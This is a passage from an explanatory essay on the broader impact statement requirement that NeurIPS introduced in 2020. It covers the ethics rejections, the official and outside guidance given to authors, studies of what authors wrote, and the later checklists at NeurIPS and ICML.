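The four rejections are also hard to judge from outside, because NeurIPS promised to publish reviews only for accepted papers. *The Ethics Board* (2021), a post on the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity, allowed that there could be legitimate reasons for rejection, such as a breach of professional ethics or results based on biased data. But it described "a fine line" between such cases and rejecting papers because people dislike their findings or research questions. Without the reviews, outsiders could not tell which kind of rejection the four were, and later authors could not use the decisions as precedents.

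### What happened to papers without a statement

About 9% of submissions, or some 850 papers, had no broader impact section, and most of the others had a section of about 100 words. The chairs did not reject any paper for omitting the section, but they required it in the camera-ready version. The written rules on formatting were stricter, since the chairs had warned in the call for papers that they might reject a paper without further review for reduced margins.

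There were good reasons for leniency in the first year. Some authors may have left the section out because they had read in February that they would not need it until later. But authors who found out about the outcome would have learned that they could leave out the required section at the review stage.

### How the rule differed from the proposal

NeurIPS kept the idea of a statement from the 2018 proposal but changed what reviewers could do about it.

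| | Hecht and colleagues' proposal for papers | NeurIPS 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Research covered | All computing research, including basic hardware | All submissions, but theoretical or very general work could opt out |
| Poor or missing account of harms | Reviewers could reject the paper | Not a ground for rejection on its own |
| Harmful work, honestly described | Publishable | The conference could reject it on ethical grounds |
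| Who judged the ethics of the work | Nobody at the paper stage | Ethics reviewers advised; the program chairs had the final say |

Under the proposal, a paper could be rejected for an inadequate account of its impacts, whereas NeurIPS threatened rejection only over the research itself. The conditional acceptances are a partial exception, because some flagged papers could be published only after their impact statements were improved. For all other papers, a vague statement carried no penalty.

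It is less clear how far NeurIPS went in rejecting harmful work. The chairs attributed the four rejections to ethical considerations, which could mean dangerous applications, careless treatment of people's data, or both. If all four were about data, NeurIPS was acting more as SIGCOMM's committee had with Encore than judging research by its effects on society.

### Could candour count against an author?

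Hullman saw a problem with this arrangement. Reviewers were supposed to judge the broader impact section only on how well it covered the good and bad effects, but they could also flag the paper for ethical concerns, and might learn of a concern only because the section described it well. If the ethics reviewers then recommended rejection, the chairs could still truthfully say that they had not rejected the paper solely because of its statement, even though the statement had, in Hullman's words, "handed over the matches that started the fire". An author who knew of a problem that reviewers were unlikely to spot would therefore be slightly safer not mentioning it.

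The argument is strongest when only the authors know about the problem. Suppose a team trains a model on medical records and discovers afterward that some patients had never agreed to share them. Disclosing this would risk a flag and perhaps a rejection. Nothing else in the paper reveals the problem, so reviewers are unlikely to find out if the authors leave it out, but readers might then reuse the data without knowing.

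Authors have much less reason to stay silent about a danger when it is obvious. Any reviewer can see that a method for generating realistic faces might help someone make fake videos, so authors reveal nothing new by saying so. Leaving it out might even hurt them, because ethics reviewers who receive such a paper will want to know whether its authors have thought about misuse, and the chairs made some acceptances conditional on a clearer discussion of risks.

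NeurIPS rejected only four papers on ethical grounds, so an ordinary author had little to fear from candour. But that was almost a third of the thirteen papers that reached the ethics reviewers. Authors with a serious problem to disclose had the most reason to worry about that rate, and their disclosures would have been the most useful.

It is unclear whether fear of ethics review made anyone hold back. Nanayakkara and colleagues thought statements had plausibly played a role in flagging papers, but knew of little official information about it. In *AI Ethics Statements*, Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021) found that words related to "positive" were more common in the published statements than words related to "negative", and listed incentives to play down harms among the difficulties with the requirement. Fear of review is only one possible reason for that tilt, since authors also like to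 advertise their work. Abuhamad and Rheault's survey suggests that fear was not the main reason, because authors who believed that nobody would take their statements into account had little reason to worry about what they wrote.

The 2018 proposal would have reduced the problem. Hecht's advice for NeurIPS authors, which Hullman quotes, held that reviewers should judge submissions only for the "rigor with which they disclose their impacts", not for the impacts themselves. Under that rule, the team with the medical records could describe the likely harm to patients without giving reviewers a reason to reject the paper. The team might still leave the harm out, since reviewers cannot penalise an omission they don't know about. NeurIPS also could not have followed the advice completely without giving up its power to reject a paper like theirs.

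## The guidance given to authors and what they wrote

NeurIPS announced the requirement in February 2020, less than four months before papers were due in early June. Authors had to learn to write a section that few machine learning papers had included, often about projects that were nearly finished. The conference gave them some model sentences, a few prompts and one example, and referred them to outside researchers for further guidance.

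### Official guidance

In its FAQ, NeurIPS gave authors wording they could adapt. For theoretical work, it offered the sentence "This work does not present any foreseeable societal consequence." For a method or an application, it provided a fill-in-the-blank outline with one sentence on positive impact, one on possible negative consequences and the reasons for them, and one on what might happen if the system failed.

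A researcher with a method for generating realistic faces could complete this outline in a few minutes. The method could make film effects cheaper, people might use it to make fake videos, and a failure might produce distorted images. This answer covers both good and bad outcomes, as the call for papers required, but it leaves out how likely the fake videos are, who would suffer from them and what anyone could do about them. Hecht and colleagues had wanted evidence and remedies, and the outline did not include either.

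The conference's mandatory LaTeX template, a file that sets a paper's format, also suggested four points for authors to cover. Ashurst and colleagues quote it as saying that authors who believed the section was not applicable to them could "simply state this". This opt-out was broader than the one in the FAQ, which applied only to very theoretical or general work.

The FAQ gave one example, a section of a paper by Gillick and colleagues. Nanayakkara and colleagues identify the paper as *Breaking Speech Recognizers to Imagine Lyrics*, by Jon Gillick and David Bamman, published at NeurIPS in 2019, and describe its concluding statement as very similar to a broader impact statement. The statement's 191 words gave authors an idea of the expected length, but a paper about song lyrics offered little guidance to someone with a new proof about optimisation or a system for reading medical scans.

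### Hecht's post and the GovAI guide

For further help, the FAQ linked to the 2018 proposal, a post Hecht had written for NeurIPS authors, and a guide from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), then part of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

Hecht gave the advice to judge only the rigour of disclosure in a post for authors because many of them would also be reviewing that year. Hecht also recommended a "big tent" approach while norms were still developing, which presumably meant accepting many styles of statement if they were honest and well supported. In the passage Hullman quotes, Hecht added that NeurIPS's leaders "should probably address this directly". Authors were learning how to review the statements from someone who was not a program chair and could only recommend a standard.

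Hecht also advised authors to start writing their statements early, while they could still change the project. This was good advice for later years, but the announcement came too late for most 2020 papers. Nanayakkara and colleagues thought authors had most likely written their statements late in the research, because they described impacts in retrospect.

The GovAI guide, *A Guide to Writing the NeurIPS Impact Statement* (2020), was written by Markus Anderljung, Carolyn Ashurst, Allan Dafoe, Yarin Gal, Jan Leike, Carina Prunkl and Toby Shevlane. This account relies on GovAI's summary page and on papers that discuss the guide. On the summary page, GovAI calls the guide unofficial and hopes that assessing impacts could, over time, improve the machine learning community's expertise in technology governance and help build ties with other researchers and policymakers. According to Nanayakkara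 and colleagues, the guide offered questions to work through, several example statements and an "Impact Stack" meant to help authors think systematically about the layers of a technology's impact. It therefore had much of what the official guidance lacked, but authors had to follow a link to find it and NeurIPS did not require them to use it.

The FAQ did not link to any tutorials or training sessions. Prunkl and colleagues recommended in February 2021 that NeurIPS or other organisations provide them.

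The NeurIPS workshop on research ethics took place on 12 December 2020, six months after the submission deadline and seven weeks after camera-ready versions were due. The organisers had invited papers on what makes for good ethical reflection and how researchers can prepare for it. Authors needed the answers in the spring, before they submitted, so the workshop was more useful to the people who would write the next year's rules.

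### What were the statements for?

Prunkl and colleagues complained that NeurIPS had not explained the precise purpose of the statements. The purpose might have been to raise awareness, anticipate impacts, identify unethical research, encourage discussion or make researchers take responsibility.

The statement's purpose affected what authors needed to write. If the conference wanted to find unethical research, authors needed to be frank about how they had obtained their data. If it wanted to warn policymakers, authors needed to describe likely applications in language that non-specialists could follow. If it simply wanted to make researchers think, the published text hardly mattered.

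Prunkl and colleagues also called for better guidance, citing the British nanoscience applicants who had felt lost without it. They acknowledged that very prescriptive guidance invites boilerplate, while too little guidance produces poor statements.

Five of the six people who wrote this criticism had also written the GovAI guide, and they thank the guide's other two authors in their acknowledgements. People who have written guidance are likely to think that authors need it. However, Hullman did not publish at NeurIPS, had no guide to promote, and was just as puzzled after reading the official documents and attending some of the workshops. Hullman inferred four aims: practice in thinking about ethics, more balanced reporting, ideas for research that would reduce harm, and data on how researchers respond to an ethics prompt. Hullman still could not tell what incentive an author had to do a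 good job.

### How authors went about it

Abuhamad and Rheault, who worked at the Montreal company Element AI, also asked in their survey how authors had written their statements. Of the 37 respondents who had submitted papers, 31 had written the statement with their co-authors and no outside help. The vast majority had spent less than two hours on it, and almost half said it had not been challenging.

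Two hours may be plenty for a paper on the theory of sorting, but it is very little time to read about how hospitals would use a medical system and find out which patients it might fail. Yet 43% of those who had submitted were confident or very confident that their statement met the requirement, although nearly all of them found it unclear how reviewers would judge it. Perhaps they assumed that the requirement was easy to meet.

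Some respondents resented the task. One wrote, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." Others said they did not feel qualified. Some supporters of the requirement most valued the thinking it involved. When asked what would have helped most, 92% chose examples of statements, followed by guidelines. The GovAI guide had both, but many respondents may never have opened it.

Respondents who had sought help seemed to have fewer papers rejected, but Abuhamad and Rheault warned that the sample might be too small to support a conclusion. They also did not compare their respondents with NeurIPS authors as a whole. People with strong opinions for or against the requirement were probably more likely to answer.

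### From two words to 4,337

Ashurst and colleagues avoided this sampling problem by collecting the statements from all 1,898 papers in the published proceedings. The mean length was 169 words, or about seven sentences, and the median was 138 words. The sample includes only accepted papers, and their authors could revise the section after review, so the figures do not measure the statements as reviewers saw them.

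The shortest statements read only "Not applicable". *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, which presented OpenAI's language model GPT-3 and won one of the conference's best paper awards, had the longest, at 4,337 words. Its statement discussed misuse, fairness and energy use in detail, and this analysis was the main contribution of some of the paper's authors. Most teams could not assign several people to the social effects of their work, but many could have written more than "Not applicable". NeurIPS set no minimum length or standard of quality, so both kinds of statement met the requirement.

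About 10% of papers (185) opted out. Ashurst and colleagues counted every statement of more than 60 words as a genuine attempt and read the other 361. They found 74 of these ambiguous and classed 45 of the 74 as opt-outs. The share could be from 7% to 11%, depending on how the ambiguous statements are classed.

Opt-out rates varied widely by field. A quarter of theory papers and 24% of optimisation papers opted out, compared with 2% of papers on applications and 1% of those on social aspects of machine learning. Three quarters of theory papers therefore included some kind of statement, although NeurIPS had told their authors that they did not need to. Ashurst and colleagues took this as a sign of engagement. It may be partly that, but under their 60-word rule, a long explanation of why a theorem has no social consequences would also count as an attempt.

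Length also varied among applied fields. Statements in natural language processing, which covers systems that work with text, averaged 223 words even without the GPT-3 paper, while those in computer vision, which includes facial recognition, averaged 166. Length is a poor measure of quality, since a good paragraph on one serious risk is more useful than a page of general remarks about society. Ashurst and colleagues did not grade the statements.

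### What the statements discussed

Nanayakkara and colleagues read a random sample of 300 of the statements and sorted passages into themes as they went. One of the three researchers did the sorting and met regularly with the others to check the groupings. They stopped when further statements added little new.

Efficiency was the most common theme, appearing in 30% of statements. Authors mainly treated it as a technical benefit, such as faster training, though some connected it to lower costs or energy use. Bias came next at 24%, then robustness and reliability at 21%, and privacy at 19%. About 10% discussed the environment. Only 6% discussed effects on work, the subject of the home-care example in the 2018 proposal, although many of the papers may have had no obvious connection to jobs.

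Some authors did what Hecht and colleagues had hoped for, naming a group of people their work might harm and explaining how. One team had developed an algorithm that could plan across thousands of cases at once, far more than a person could handle, and warned that it might encourage automated calls and texts that displaced community health workers. Another team worked on scores that predict disease from people's genes. They explained that the scores were less accurate for people without European ancestry, because most of the underlying studies used people with it, and could make health disparities worse.

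Many statements were much less detailed. Some authors wrote only about benefits or their contribution to the research field, and some declared that their work had no negative impacts. It was also common to give a favourable account with a short warning at the end. For example, a paper on reinforcement learning (training a system by trial and error) closed by noting that any such method might have military uses, which is true but not specific to the paper's method.

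Authors suggested ways to reduce harm less often than they described impacts. In about 21% of statements, they recommended ways to use AI more safely or effectively, such as having a person check a system's output. In 24%, they said or implied who should act, often the companies and practitioners who would deploy the technology.

These percentages show how often authors raised a subject, not whether they were right about it. A statement on facial recognition that mentioned privacy but left out wrongful arrests would still count toward the privacy theme. Someone who knows each application would have to compare the statement with the likely harms to find such omissions.

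Authors also interpreted the assignment differently. According to Ashurst and colleagues, some considered only immediate impacts, such as those within six months, and some considered only impacts that their work newly introduced. Others wrote about reproducibility, which is a matter of good research practice rather than a consequence for society. These differences are consistent with Prunkl and colleagues' view that the purpose was unclear.

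### Did the guidance make a difference?

Authors certainly read some of the guidance. Nanayakkara and colleagues found statements that repeated the FAQ's sentence about theoretical work, usually without giving a reason for it. Ashurst and colleagues noticed others that closely followed the template's four prompts. These similarities don't show that the guidance improved authors' thinking. It might even have discouraged some who would otherwise have written something more thoughtful.

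None of the three studies can separate the effect of the guidance from other influences. All authors had access to the same FAQ and template, so there was no comparison group. The published statements do not record who had read Hecht's post or the GovAI guide. The survey did record outside help, but authors who looked for help may have already been more conscientious or had colleagues who knew about ethics. Bias may have been a popular theme because the call for papers mentioned unfair bias, or because researchers were already discussing it widely.

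NeurIPS could have answered the question with an experiment, by sending a detailed guide to a random half of its authors and asking experts to grade the statements without knowing which authors had received the guide. The conference has since run randomised experiments on its reviewing.

### The 2021 checklist

The next program chairs dropped the compulsory section after one year. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021) wrote in *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* that they had read authors' survey responses, listened to the December workshop and consulted other researchers. They concluded that authors wanted more guidance on responsible research and more flexibility in how they discussed it. They still called the introduction of the statements, together with ethics review, "a huge step forward for the community."

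The replacement was a checklist of questions about reproducibility, research ethics and social impact, including whether authors had discussed potential negative effects on society. Authors could answer yes, no or not applicable, and "no" was not in itself a reason for rejection. The chairs put the checklist into the LaTeX template so that authors would see it while writing. They also promised to tell reviewers to reward authors for being open about harms, which addressed Hullman's worry that candour might count against them.

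Authors could now discuss harms anywhere in the paper, but the discussion counted toward the page limit. The chairs raised the limit from eight pages to nine and encouraged authors to prioritize social impacts in the extra page. Ashurst and colleagues pointed out that authors could still use the page for something else, such as another experiment.

Many 2021 papers seem to have left out any discussion of societal impact. Liu and colleagues searched that year's papers for phrases such as "societal impact" and found a discussion in 768, or 33%. The search could have missed discussions that used other words, although they found none when they read a dozen of the papers it had passed over. In 2020, about 90% of papers had contained at least an attempt at a statement. The fall is far too large to be due only to the search method, so the 2020 rule must have led many authors to write statements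 they would not have written voluntarily.

The median statement in the main text was 113 words, somewhat shorter than in 2020, although the remaining authors might be expected to be the most committed and to write more. The page limit may be part of the reason.

### The current rules

In its handbook for the main track, NeurIPS (2026) still requires authors to complete the checklist but not to write a section titled "broader impacts". They should still consider negative effects on society, and any discussion of these must fit within the page limit. Authors now have much more guidance than in 2020, because the handbook includes a code of ethics that lists eight areas of concern, such as surveillance and the environment, with further reading on each.

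The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) has kept closer to the 2020 design. In its 2026 call for papers, ICML uses almost the same words as NeurIPS did to require a separate statement on a paper's potential broader impact. The statement does not count toward the page limit. Authors whose work raises only well-established issues may copy a two-sentence stock statement that the paper aims to advance machine learning and has many potential consequences, "none of which we feel must be specifically highlighted here." ICML warns authors that this text will be visible if a reviewer flags the paper for ethics review.

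The stock sentences save time both for authors who have nothing to add and for those who have not thought about the impacts. Hullman (2024), in *A suggestion on how to improve the broader impacts statement requirement*, made fun of these sentences and proposed that authors instead discuss impacts alongside related work, citing existing critical research. Authors already know how to survey a literature, and they would not have to work out the harms alone. One commenter on the post objected that authors in a hurry would copy the same few citations from paper to paper. That seems likely, though a copied citation would still lead interested readers to research on the harm.

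ICML itself offers authors little new advice on what to write. For tips, the 2026 call links to a post written for NeurIPS 2020.
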